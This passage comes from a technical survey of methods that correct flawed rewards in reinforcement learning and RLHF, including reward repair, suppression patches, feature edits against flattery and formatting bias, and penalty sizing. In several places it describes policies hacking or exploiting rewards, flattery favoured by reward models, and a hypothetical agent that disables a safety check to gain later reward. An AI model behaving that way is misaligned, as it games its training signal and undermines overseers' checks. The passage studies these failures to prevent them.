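The disagreement term is meant to prevent the last failure. Removing both added terms made performance worse and less stable in all four tasks. Removing only the agreement term did the most harm in the pandemic task, and removing only the disagreement term did the most harm in the insulin task. In the other two tasks, either term alone was enough. The comparisons with the reference policy also mattered, since residual reward modelling with the new loss needed more data than the full method in every task except traffic.

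The method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with a good one. The old reward, however, had to contain useful information. When it was replaced with a random network in the tomato task, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance. Performance in the tomato task also fell when the label noise setting was doubled, so that labellers would judge a pair correctly 75% of the time instead of 90%.

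These experiments measured how well the final policy did under the true reward. Even when the policy was good, g may not have stayed near zero where the old reward was right, because many changes to a reward can leave the best behaviour the same. The old rewards were also short formulas, each with a known flaw. Developers could apply the method to a learned reward model, since it only needs something that returns a score. But such a model may have many more errors, spread across many kinds of behaviour.

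### What the comparisons cannot reach

The repair works only on behaviour that the policy tries, so it can miss good behaviour that the old reward undervalues. The table shows an example with invented scores, modelled on a counterexample in the paper.

| Option | Old reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C (the reference policy's choice) | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 8 |

The policy first chooses A, which loses to C, and the correction lowers A below C. The policy then chooses B, which beats C. The old reward already ranked B above C, so the agreement term discourages any further change. D is the best option, but the policy never tries it.

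The paper proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof makes strong assumptions. The labels must be free of errors and measure regret, which is how much reward a trajectory gives up compared with optimal behaviour. The comparisons must cover every trajectory that either policy can produce. The repaired reward must agree with all of the labels, training must find the best policy for it, and the two added terms must shrink to zero.

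Under these assumptions, the policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its trajectories never rank below the reference policy's under that reward. The repaired reward agrees with the labels, and the labels agree with the true reward, so the policy's trajectories are also at least as good as the reference policy's under the true reward.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the experiments, because they used noisy labels based on total reward. A second theorem limits how much reward the method loses while learning, but it covers a version with extra exploration that the researchers did not use in these four tasks. A guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference policy is very weak when that policy is random.

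Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also show that the repaired reward is unhackable in the sense defined by Skalse and colleagues, but only when comparing the trained policy with the reference policy. Other policies may still exploit it.

After repairing the rewards, the researchers trained new policies on them, first for the usual number of steps and then for longer. Longer training improved the pandemic policies and did not harm the traffic policies, but the insulin policies eventually exploited the repaired reward and got worse. One likely reason is that longer training reached behaviour that no comparison had covered. The researchers advise training on a repaired reward for the same number of steps as during the repair, which limits how long developers can rely on the correction.

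### Lowering the reward around a flagged state

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, correct a reward learned from demonstrations, such as recordings of a simulated robot walking. The reward comes from a set of autoencoders, networks that compress a state into a few numbers, called its latent vector, and then reconstruct the state from them. The autoencoders train only on demonstrated states, so they should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, and a smaller reconstruction error gives a higher reward. But they may also reconstruct an unusual motionless pose well, and the robot could then earn rewards by standing still.

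A suppression patch is a local correction that lowers the reward near a flagged state. With a single autoencoder, the patched reward for a state s is

patched reward = r(s) − λ × S(s), limited to the range from 0 to the maximum reward

S(s) = the smaller of 1 and Σ η × exp(−distance² / (2σ²))

The sum runs over all patches. Each patch has a strength η and a width σ, and the distance is between the latent vectors of s and the patch's flagged state. With several autoencoders, the method weights each autoencoder's patches by how strongly the model assigns the state to that autoencoder.

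Take one patch with η equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.5, in a region where the original reward is 0.8 everywhere.

| Distance from the flagged state | Width 0.5 | Width 1 | Width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The penalty weight sets how much reward the flagged state loses, and the width sets how far the reduction spreads. A patch has half its full effect at about 1.18 widths from the flagged state. In a ten-dimensional latent space, the size used for one of the robots, doubling the width makes the affected region about a thousand times larger.

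Patches can also combine to lower the reward at a state nobody flagged. If two patches of width 1 have centres 2 units apart, each has a value of 0.61 at the midpoint. Their sum exceeds the limit of 1, so the reward there is 0.30, as low as at the flagged states.

### Testing each patch on protected behaviour

The search for flaws starts near the demonstrations and concentrates on regions where it has already found some. A separate program, the verifier, confirms each candidate. For the main benchmark, the verifier flags highly rewarded states with at least one measurement outside the range seen in the demonstrations. Such a state may be good, since a robot can also leave that range by walking better.

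Before accepting a patch, the method runs a regression test, which checks that a fix hasn't broken anything that worked. It calculates how the patch would change the reward of each protected state, here every state in the demonstrations. If any of them would lose reward, the method narrows the patch and tests again. It rejects the patch if its width falls below a set minimum.

The exponential in the formula never reaches zero, so the implementation treats values below 0.001 as zero. A patch therefore ends about 3.72 widths from its centre. If a protected state lies 2 units from a flagged one, the test narrows a patch of width 1 to about 0.54. At a distance of 1 from the flagged state, the reward is then 0.71 instead of 0.50, so protecting one neighbour also weakens the penalty on other nearby states.

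The test comes from a broader proposal in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026). Automated systems would attack a reward model, suggest corrections and test them against a library of known good behaviours. A human expert would then review the results and give final approval. In the patching experiments, programs made all the judgements.

### Patches compared with checks at every step

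A developer with a clear rule could check at every step whether the policy breaks it and reduce the reward when it does, as the detector-based penalties described earlier do. Malomgré and Simoens compared this kind of runtime check with patches in two settings.

In the first, eight simulated four-legged robots walked through narrow corridors. The researchers wrote four rules that the demonstrations didn't teach: avoid the walls, stay near the demonstrated route, keep to the right, and keep a distance from other robots. Patches raised the share of time in the correct lane from 50% to 98% and reduced collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. A strict runtime check reduced collisions further, to 0.21, but the robots got less done, scoring 1.87 on the task, compared with 2.27 with patches. The next table compares the methods at equal collision rates.

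| Method | Task score at 0.90 collisions per robot | Task score at 0.60 collisions per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 3.83 | 3.62 |
| Strict runtime check | 3.03 | 2.87 |
| Graded runtime check | 3.63 | 3.29 |

Patches clearly outperform the strict check. Their advantage over the graded check, whose penalty is less abrupt, is smaller. The exact values depend on the processor. The same code and random seed gave 1.60 collisions per robot on one type and 2.00 on another, although averages over eight seeds differed by only about 4%. These differences are far too small to explain the fall from 1.90 to 0.27.

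The second setting was harder. A four-legged robot called Ant earned 10 points for each checkpoint it passed, and the new rules limited its speed, tilt and hip movement. About 78% of the states used to train its reward model broke at least one of these rules, so the patches had to work against both the demonstrations and the task.

| Method | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 2.89 | 88.4% |
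| Patches for all three rules | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Narrow patches for hip movement | 3.30 | 70.4% |
| Hard runtime check | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Smooth runtime check | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The combined patches improved the return but left most of the violations. The hard check nearly eliminated violations, but only because the robot hardly moved and so didn't do the task. None of these policies did well. If only checkpoints count, a return of 5.22 means passing about one checkpoint every two episodes. Most runs also stopped at about 480,000 to 490,000 of the planned million steps, and the comparison has no error bars.

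A related Ant experiment helps explain why so many violations remained. The researchers scored all the demonstrated states with and without 1,063 patches for the three rules. The patches left the average reward of acceptable states unchanged, but noticeably affected only 21.4% of states that broke a rule. The average reward of those states fell from 0.63 to 0.54. In model-editing terms, the patches had good locality but poor generalisation. The evidence for locality is weaker than it appears, though, because the patches came from the same demonstrations. The task's own reward was a second obstacle because it still favoured fast movement and outweighed the patches.

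Malomgré and Simoens conclude that runtime checks may be the simpler choice for rules that are quick to check. They expect patches to be more useful when a judgement is slow. Evaluating 800 patches took about 0.4 milliseconds per state, while a network that locates body parts in an image needed almost six seconds, and human review takes minutes or hours. All their experiments used rules that are quick to check, so they haven't yet tested patches on the slow judgements that would best justify using them.

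### Side effects in the main benchmark

The main benchmark had no extra rules. The patches removed rewards outside the demonstrated range, and the policy trained on both the patched reward and the task's own reward. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over five seeds. In the last column, a runtime check enforces the demonstrated range.

| Robot | No patches | Patches | Runtime check |
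|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 342 ± 2 | 341 ± 3 | 352 ± 2 |
| Hopper | 3,540 ± 86 | 3,544 ± 76 | 3,349 ± 109 |
| Walker2d | 4,146 ± 877 | 4,535 ± 722 | 3,052 ± 1,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,646 ± 657 | 11,091 ± 307 | 9,711 ± 626 |
| Ant | 3,974 ± 1,099 | 4,816 ± 594 | 2,687 ± 1,241 |

The average score was higher with patches than without them in four of five tasks, but the spreads overlap in all five. The researchers also used the best-performing kind of patch for each robot, which favours their method. In a separate comparison of five strictness levels, every level scored below the unpatched reward on both Ant and HalfCheetah, the two robots with the largest gains in the table.

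In one variant for Swimmer, with up to 1,000 patches and no margin around the demonstrated range, the average return fell from 342 without patches to 36. This was lower than the 78 from training on the task's reward alone, without any learned reward. Malomgré and Simoens attribute the drop to patches on too many states near the edge of the demonstrations. Flagging only states further outside the range raised the return to 191, still well below the unpatched result.

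The construction procedure normally tests patches on the demonstrated states, so the collapse suggests that protecting those states isn't enough. A policy that is still learning moves clumsily and has to pass through many states that experts never visit. A better set of protected behaviours would include some from partly trained policies.

### Distance between two replies

To patch a language model's reward model in the same way, developers would need a measure of distance between replies. They could use the distance between hidden representations, but two replies can be close by this measure because they share a topic, a tone or a fault.

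Suppose a representation has only three numbers, for topic, flattery and warmth, and all replies start with a reward of 0.8. The reply about a dazzling talk is at (0, 1, 1). The warm reply to the same nervous speaker is at (0, 0, 1), a distance of 1 from it, and a flattering and warm reply about a poem is at (3, 1, 1), a distance of 3 from it. The table shows patches centred on the reply about the dazzling talk, with λ again at 0.5.

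| Reply | Width 0.27 | Width 1 | Width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, about the talk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Warm, about the talk | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Flattering, about a poem | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

With a width of 1, the patch penalises the warm reply heavily and the flattering poem review hardly at all. A wider patch reaches the poem review but gives the warm reply nearly the full penalty. If the warm reply is on the protected list, the regression test reduces the width to 0.27, and the patch then catches little beyond close paraphrases of the flagged reply. No width works, because in this representation changing the topic moves a reply farther than changing flattery to warmth. Real representations have thousands of dimensions and may separate these replies better, but developers would have to measure that first.

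The robot experiments can't settle the question, because their latent vectors have between 3 and 10 numbers and all come from one kind of autoencoder. The researchers counted how many equal-sized regions it took to cover 2,000 states outside Ant's demonstrated range. Covering 75% of them took 192 regions in the latent space and 322 in the raw measurements, though covering half took fewer in the raw measurements. This shows that fewer patches can be enough in the latent space, but it doesn't show that states close together there deserve the same reward.

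A language model also needs a slightly different regression test, which checks whether protected replies still score higher than worse replies to the same prompt.

### Editing features instead of regions

In the example, the flattering replies about the talk and the poem are far apart but have the same value for flattery. Subtracting points based only on that value would lower both replies' scores and leave the warm reply's score unchanged. Malomgré and Simoens suggest building editable rewards for language models on features like this. Two other groups have edited such features in existing reward models, and both focus on style.

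Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, targeted the preference for neatly formatted answers. They used sparse autoencoders, which IR3 also used to find hacking features, but here the networks had already been trained on the underlying language model. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) and one without.
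2. The researchers look for features that are consistently stronger in the formatted version. A feature's score is its average difference between the two versions divided by the variance of that difference, with both quantities rescaled first.
3. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, the method sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero, rebuilds the hidden states without them, and lets the rest of the network continue as usual.

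The reward model's weights don't change. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where style favours the wrong answer. The researchers report that overall performance held up. Most of the formatting features were in the second to fourth layers, where models tend to represent surface details. Flattery depends on meaning, so its features may be in later layers. That would be a problem for this method, because the autoencoders rebuilt the reward models' hidden states poorly after the tenth layer.

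Rebuilding the hidden states also changed reward scores, even before any feature was removed. In the first ten layers, the change was between 0.65 and 1.14 points, depending on the layer. If that change differs between replies, the edit affects answers that have nothing to do with formatting.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the weights of the final layer, written w. They first train a network to measure named attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, in the hidden representations. For each attribute, they calculate a direction C that shows how the representation tends to change as the attribute increases. The edit removes some of the weight along that direction:

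new w = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

With λ equal to 1, the final layer no longer assigns any reward along C. Other attributes are unchanged only if they are uncorrelated with the target. Suppose flattery and warmth both have a weight of 0.5, and flattering replies in the data are usually warm, so that C is (1, 0.6). The edit changes the weights to −0.09 for flattery and 0.15 for warmth. Warmth loses most of its reward because it rarely appears in the data without flattery. A single preference pair can penalise both attributes for the same reason.

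To limit such damage, the method uses the λ that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, it then selects the attributes that most influence the scores, without using preference labels. But a strong influence isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, confidence may raise the scores in a set of factual questions because the confident answers are more often right.

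Across five reward models, the version that combines several edits raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for further training with the augmentation method RRM. On a set of human comparisons in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, the accuracy of one reward model based on Mistral-7B rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. Liu and colleagues also used the edited Mistral model to choose among replies and to train two small policies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting replies less wordy, less sycophantic and about the same in quality.

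Benchmarks where style favours the wrong answer can hide overcorrection, because a reward model that penalised even useful formatting, such as a helpful table, would also do well on them. The accuracy budget gives some protection, but it limits only the average loss. If warmth decides 1% of the held-out pairs, an edit could reverse all of them and lower accuracy by only one percentage point. The stricter rule from suppression patching would catch this, since it narrows or rejects any correction that makes even one protected case worse. For flattery, the protected cases could be pairs in which a warm reply should beat a blunt one, or earned praise should beat faint praise, and every edit would have to preserve the better reply's lead.

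## How large can a penalty be before wanted behaviour suffers?

Even a penalty aimed at exactly the right behaviour must be the right size. If it is smaller than the reward for that behaviour, the policy keeps the behaviour. If it is much larger, the policy avoids anything that might trigger it, including acceptable behaviour that the detector sometimes flags by mistake.

### The workable range for λ

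Suppose a reward model gives a flattering reply 4 points, a warm reply 3 and a bland reply 2. The detector flags every flattering reply, 20% of warm replies and no bland ones. The table shows the average reward after the penalty.

| λ | Flattering | Warm | Bland | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2 | Flattering |
| 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 | Warm |
| 6 | −2 | 1.8 | 2 | Bland |

A penalty of half a point is too small because, before any penalty, the flattering reply scores a full point higher than the warm one. With a penalty of 6 points, false alarms lower the warm reply's score by 1.2 points on average, which is more than its lead over the bland reply. The warm reply scores highest only when the penalty, λ, is between 1.25 and 5 points.

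λ has an upper limit only because the detector wrongly flags some warm replies. If it never flagged them, any λ above 1 would work. If it flagged 60% of them, no λ would work, because flattering replies would score highest when λ was below 2 points and bland replies when it was above. Developers would then need a better detector.

An agent that is penalised too heavily can learn to do nothing, much as a chatbot can learn to give bland replies. In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) scale the penalty to the reward. When a classifier flags an action with a positive reward, they multiply that reward by a factor between 0 and 1, so the penalty never makes it negative. A factor of 0.5 removes 2 points from a reward of 4 but only 0.1 from a reward of 0.2. They warn that too strong a cut can still interfere with training, and suggest training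 several policies with different factors and keeping the best. Unwanted behaviour fell significantly in all three of their simulated tasks, while performance held up or improved in two and dropped slightly in the third.

### Why penalties alone lead to inaction

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step of a proof. In one version, the model lost points for steps that caused errors and earned nothing for progress or for finishing. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs, since it could avoid penalties by attempting nothing. Three versions that gave credit without penalties kept working in every run. A version with both penalties and credit collapsed in two runs and reached a perfect success rate in one.

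Li and Shi explain the collapse by the spread of rewards within a group. For a reward made of an outcome O and a penalty λ × d, the variance is

Var(reward) = Var(O) + λ² × Var(d) − 2λ × Cov(O, d)

If every attempt fails, O is the same throughout the group and only the λ² term remains. For example, suppose the model makes an error in two of four failed attempts and gives up in the other two. With λ at 0.5, the rewards are −0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, so giving up has an advantage of +0.25. A smaller λ doesn't help under the original GRPO, which divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. If one of the attempts with an error had instead succeeded without one and earned 1 point, its advantage would be +0.875 and giving up would have an advantage of −0.125.

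Their recipe therefore keeps the outcome reward and adds a credit for the compliant action, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an account. The policy also sees a few scripted examples of compliance, because a credit can't reinforce an action the policy never tries. The penalty applies only to specific actions a program can recognise. Penalising a lack of progress would again favour taking no steps.

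On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a four-billion-parameter policy trained with penalties broke rules 0.66 times per episode, compared with 3.71 for one trained on outcomes alone. It had not become passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 for the other policy. However, the two policies solved only 9.7% and 12.2% of the tasks, so there was little success for a penalty to reduce. Li and Shi report high task success with almost no violations on simpler tasks they built themselves.

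Rules that have little to do with the task can also cause a collapse. In simulated airline customer service, an agent trained with a generic rule about confirming before acting soon learned to avoid risky actions altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policies prevented this, but the training reward rose less than it did without any rules (from 0.10 to 0.35, compared with 0.09 to 0.50).

A further experiment compared a fixed rule with a model that judged its own behaviour. About 6% of the model's flags were wrong, and Li and Shi blame these false alarms for the failure of its judgements as a training signal. Task success with the fixed rule averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give, although Li and Shi call the rule decisive in every run.

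Li and Shi say that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction. They also describe the theorem-proving results as noisy and are more confident in the pattern of survival than in the exact figures. The finding that penalties fail completely without any positive reward is the most reliable of these, partly because the theory predicts it.

### Penalties that add up

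Several small penalties can have the effect of one large penalty. Suppose a lively social media post earns 0.6 points and a bare headline with a link earns 0.35. One penalty of 0.2 leaves the lively post ahead, at 0.4. A second lowers it to 0.2, so the bare headline scores higher.

*RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a model with half a billion parameters that wrote posts about news articles. Its reward depended on how closely a post resembled posts that had done well on the social network Bluesky. After about 100 steps of the first long run, all eight posts in a group consisted of the same title and link. The developers added penalties for repetition and lack of variety, among other faults. The model then began to repeat its prompt, and later its system prompt.

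They blame the combined penalties, but their figures conflict:

- They put the harmful total at up to 0.85 points, against typical positive rewards of 0.1 to 0.8. The penalties they list add up to between 0.85 and 1.0.
- They say the solution was to cut the maximum total from 2.8 to 0.85. By this account, 0.85 is the safe total.
- They recommend a maximum of 50% of typical positive rewards. Even for a reward of 0.8, this would be 0.4, less than half of the total they adopted.

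The listed penalties may be the reduced ones, since nearly the same values appear in the description of the final system. If so, the original total was 2.8, more than three times the highest typical reward, and the account would be consistent. The 50% rule would still have no experiment supporting it.

Even with corrected figures, this is an anecdote about one very small model. Krishnan and Evans also rewrote the system prompt to stop the model from repeating it, so the smaller penalties may not be the only reason for the improvement. Penalties also can't fully explain the first collapse. Identical posts have advantages of zero, so training couldn't move the model away from them, but that doesn't explain how the model came to produce them.

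Comparing the total penalty with typical rewards gives a useful warning, but the differences in reward between replies matter more. If every reply earns between 0.7 and 0.8, a penalty of 0.2 is only about a quarter of the reward but twice the largest difference between replies.

### Letting the violation rate set λ

Constrained training replaces the choice of a price with the choice of a limit. The policy maximises its reward subject to a ceiling on average violations, and an automatic rule adjusts λ:

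new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + step size × (violation rate − limit)

With a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 2, a violation rate of 0.20 raises λ by 2 × 0.15 = 0.30, and a rate of 0.03 lowers it by 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The penalty therefore grows while the violation rate is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. If the policy stops doing anything, the violation rate is 0 and λ falls by 0.10 per update, which gives the policy a chance to recover, provided it still sometimes attempts the task.

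Two papers from 2023 brought this approach into RLHF. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then adjusted the weight between them during training. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues instead used constraints to try to keep each reward model's score from going past the point where it stops tracking quality.

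IR3 (2026) applies the same idea by capping the hacking part of a reward. The cap reduced needless refusals about as much as a fixed extra penalty did, so setting the weight automatically removed the need to choose one by hand but didn't produce a better policy.

False alarms are more dangerous here than under a fixed penalty. Suppose training has removed all flattery, but the detector still flags 6% of acceptable replies. The measured rate is above the 5% limit, so λ keeps rising by 0.02 at every update. Eventually the penalty suppresses the acceptable behaviour that the detector flags as flattery. Developers can avoid this by setting the limit above the detector's false-alarm rate or by capping λ.

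An average violation rate also doesn't show where the violations occur. A policy that never flatters on 90% of prompts and flatters half the time on the other 10% has a violation rate of 5%. If that 10% comes entirely from people asking about their business plans, the policy satisfies the constraint but serves those users badly.

### A penalty that levels off

Developers can also limit how much any one reply can lose. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a length penalty of this kind for coding agents and other tasks. It applies only to successful attempts, and only on tasks where the success rate is high enough, so that the policy can still explore long solutions to hard problems. The deduction is

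X × [(ℓ/ℓ* − 1 − δ) / (s − δ)]^γ, with the bracket limited to between 0 and 1

where ℓ is the attempt's length and ℓ* is a reference length taken from successful attempts at the same task. An attempt can exceed the reference by a share δ at no cost. The deduction then grows until the excess reaches s, where it stops at its maximum, X. The exponent γ sets the shape of the rise.

The next table uses invented settings: a reference of 10,000 tokens, δ = 0.2, s = 1.2, γ = 1 and X = 0.3. The last column shows what happens if the same slope continues without a maximum.

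| Length of a successful attempt | Reward with the maximum | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 17,000 tokens | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 22,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50,000 tokens | 0.70 | −0.14 |

A failed attempt earns 0, so the maximum penalty ensures that even a very long correct solution scores above a wrong one. But the policy gains nothing by shortening a solution from 50,000 tokens to 22,000, because both lengths incur the maximum penalty. The penalty also depends only on length, so a careful solution that runs extra tests loses as much as a rambling one of the same length.

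Xiaomi's developers say that the length penalty improved generalisation and slowed the growth in token use, but they give no figures for this. Token use still generally rose during training, along with performance.

### Rebalancing the push against bad steps

*MiMo-V2.6* also describes penalties for specific mistakes within an attempt, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. Adding these penalties can make the policy's output increasingly random, so Xiaomi's developers offset each one elsewhere in the batch.

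Suppose a batch contains one failed attempt of ten tokens, each with an advantage of −1, and a rule flags two of them. Doubling the penalty on the flagged tokens would bring the total advantage from −10 to −12. To compensate, the method raises the other eight tokens' advantages from −1 to −0.75. The total is still −10, but the flagged tokens now account for −4 of it instead of −2.

In a successful attempt where each token has an advantage of +1, the two flagged tokens get 0 and the other eight get +1.25, so the total stays at +10. Limits on both adjustments prevent extreme rescaling, but the totals can change when a limit applies.

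How the rule treats successful attempts matters for behaviour such as flattery, which often appears in highly rated replies. Flattery in a successful reply would be neither reinforced nor directly penalised, so it could become less common only through training on failed replies or competition from unflagged text. This would do less damage to surrounding behaviour, but it may be too weak to suppress a habit that raters like.

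A separate rule drops updates on tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. The bounds start at one fifth and five times the original probability, so a token generated at 0.10 counts only while its current probability is between 0.02 and 0.50. Positive and negative updates have separate bounds, which Xiaomi's developers adjust during training. When the output becomes too random, they narrow the bounds for positive updates and widen those for negative ones, and they do the opposite when it becomes too uniform. The rule restrains each update, but the policy keeps generating new attempts, so a token can lose probability again in later rounds.

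### Making low scores count for more

Adding up several rewards can hide a serious fault. Suppose reply A scores −2 for harmlessness and 6 for helpfulness, while reply B scores 1.5 and 2.5. Both total 4, although A may be dangerous.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a remedy from economics, where each extra unit of a good is often worth less than the one before. They bend a reward r around a threshold τ. With the settings they chose, τ is 0 and the new reward is

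- 2r when r is 0 or less
- log(r + 1) when r is above 0

They applied this only to harmlessness. Reply A's total falls to −4 + 6 = 2 and reply B's to 0.92 + 2.5 = 3.42, so B now scores clearly higher.

Gemma 2B, a small open model, was trained with the bent reward and with the plain sum, and a language model compared the results. Excluding ties, the bent reward won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%, which implies that more than half of all the harmlessness comparisons were ties. The plain sum also gave harmlessness less weight below the threshold than the bent reward did, so a sum with double weight on harmlessness would be a fairer test of whether the bend itself helps.

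A curve of this shape discourages risk, which can favour bland replies. For example, a candid reply might score 3 half the time and −1 the other half, while a bland one always scores 0.5. On the original scale, the candid reply has the higher average, at 1. After the transformation, its average is (1.39 − 2) / 2 = −0.31, while the bland reply gets 0.41. Developers may want this caution in a harmlessness score, but in a score for tact or tone it could teach a policy to stop giving honest criticism.

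### Looking for rare bad replies

A larger penalty does little to suppress a reply that the policy almost never produces during training. If a reply has a probability of one in 10,000, most groups won't contain it, whatever λ is. When it is absent, its probability changes only indirectly, through updates on other replies.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with RePULSe. It trains a second language model to write the replies that the policy should avoid. The second model aims for a distribution in which each reply's weight is

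policy's probability × e^(−k × reward)

where k sets how strongly low rewards attract attention. Suppose the policy writes an acceptable reply with a reward of 2 in 999 cases out of 1,000, and a terrible one with a reward of −5 in the remaining case. With k at 1, the weights are about 0.135 and 0.148, so the terrible reply makes up just over half of the new distribution. RePULSe then directly lowers the policy's probability of the replies found this way, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy's own replies maintains the average reward.

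In a toy experiment, a small model completed a single prompt with up to two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

The researchers also trained models with 135 million and one billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and avoiding very low-scoring replies than standard training, at least where such replies were already rare. It also did better than changing the reward to punish low scores more heavily. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers gave each the same number of samples. RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per step, so it made only about half as many updates to the policy.

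The method's advantage depends on training for long enough. With a weaker KL penalty, the policies took longer to settle, and standard methods given twice as many updates did much better. The models were also tiny by current standards. If a policy rarely gives bad replies at the start, the second model may have too little to learn from.

The tests used the same reward model as training to identify bad replies. If that model gives low scores to replies in an acceptable dialect or to unusual but correct answers, RePULSe will find and suppress those too. An ordinary penalty would seldom reach such replies, so a more thorough search makes the reward model's mistakes more harmful.

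### Blocking an action instead of pricing it

Leike and colleagues argue that blocking an action can work better than attaching a large negative reward to it, because later rewards can make up for the penalty. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for disabling a safety check, but then earns 3 extra points at each of the next five steps, leaving it 5 points ahead. A penalty of 20 would outweigh that gain, but not the gain from ten such steps. The agent may also disable the check because it wrongly expects such a gain. If the action is blocked, the agent can't take it, whatever rewards it expects.

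To block actions that lead to unacceptable outcomes, people have to know which actions those are. This is feasible for deleting a database but much harder for flattery, because the same sentence may be earned praise in one conversation and manipulation in another. A block can also suppress wanted behaviour. In the Ant experiment, a hard runtime check nearly eliminated violations but left the robot hardly moving.

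### What the limits leave unprotected

The methods in this section limit different things, and the KL term adds another kind of limit.

| Method | What it bounds |
|---|---|
| Constrained training | The average rate of detected violations |
| Penalty that levels off | The most that one reply can lose |
| Rebalancing | The total positive and negative push in a batch, unless a limit on rescaling applies |
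| Dropping updates outside set bounds | How far a token's probability can move before its update stops counting |
| KL term | Nothing strictly, but it charges for distance from the old policy |
| Curved rewards and RePULSe | Nothing strictly, but they put more effort into avoiding low scores |
| Blocking | Whether a listed action can happen |

None of these limits specifically protects warmth. Suppose 1% of prompts come from distressed users, and half of the old policy's replies to them were warm. If training removes all the warm replies and leaves the others in the same proportions, the KL divergence on those prompts is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.5, the KL term subtracts about 0.35 points per reply, which a moderate penalty can outweigh. Averaged over all prompts, the divergence rises by only 0.007, so a developer watching the average would probably miss the change.

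Developers can also constrain warmth, using a second weight that adjusts automatically. For example, they could require at least 60% of replies to distressed users to contain some reassurance. If the share fell to 50%, a step size of 2 would raise the bonus for reassurance by 0.20. This method requires a reliable detector for warmth as well as one for flattery, and the policy could meet the target by adding a stock phrase.

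## What did developers do when deployed models picked up a rewarded habit?

OpenAI has published accounts of two habits that its chatbots picked up during training. In one case it removed the reward that caused the habit, and in the other it went back to an earlier version of the model. Both times it also used a written instruction as a stopgap. It doesn't mention penalizing the habit in either account.

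### Goblins and the reward for playfulness

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The words usually appeared in metaphors. The increase didn't look alarming at first, but users and staff noticed a much bigger one with GPT-5.4.

Most of the goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest.

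The prompt explained only part of this. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses containing either word. Comparing responses to the same task is a sound approach, but OpenAI doesn't say how large the score differences were. The responses with those words may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case a reward for playfulness alone would produce the same pattern.

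The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit spread. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. The spread was less even in production, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin references grew about 40-fold under Nerdy, 8-fold under Quirky and 5-fold under Cynical, but hardly changed under Professional and Efficient. The habit may have spread mainly to personalities with a similar tone. However, each personality also has its own prompt, and an instruction to sound professional could have suppressed the references.

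### How reused responses could spread the habit

A reward given under one prompt can change behaviour under another because the policy uses the same weights for both. OpenAI also proposes a route through reused training data:

1. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins.
2. The policy mentions goblins more often in the responses it writes during training.
3. Developers put some of these responses into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.
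4. The model trained on this data mentions goblins even more readily, and its responses can enter the next dataset.

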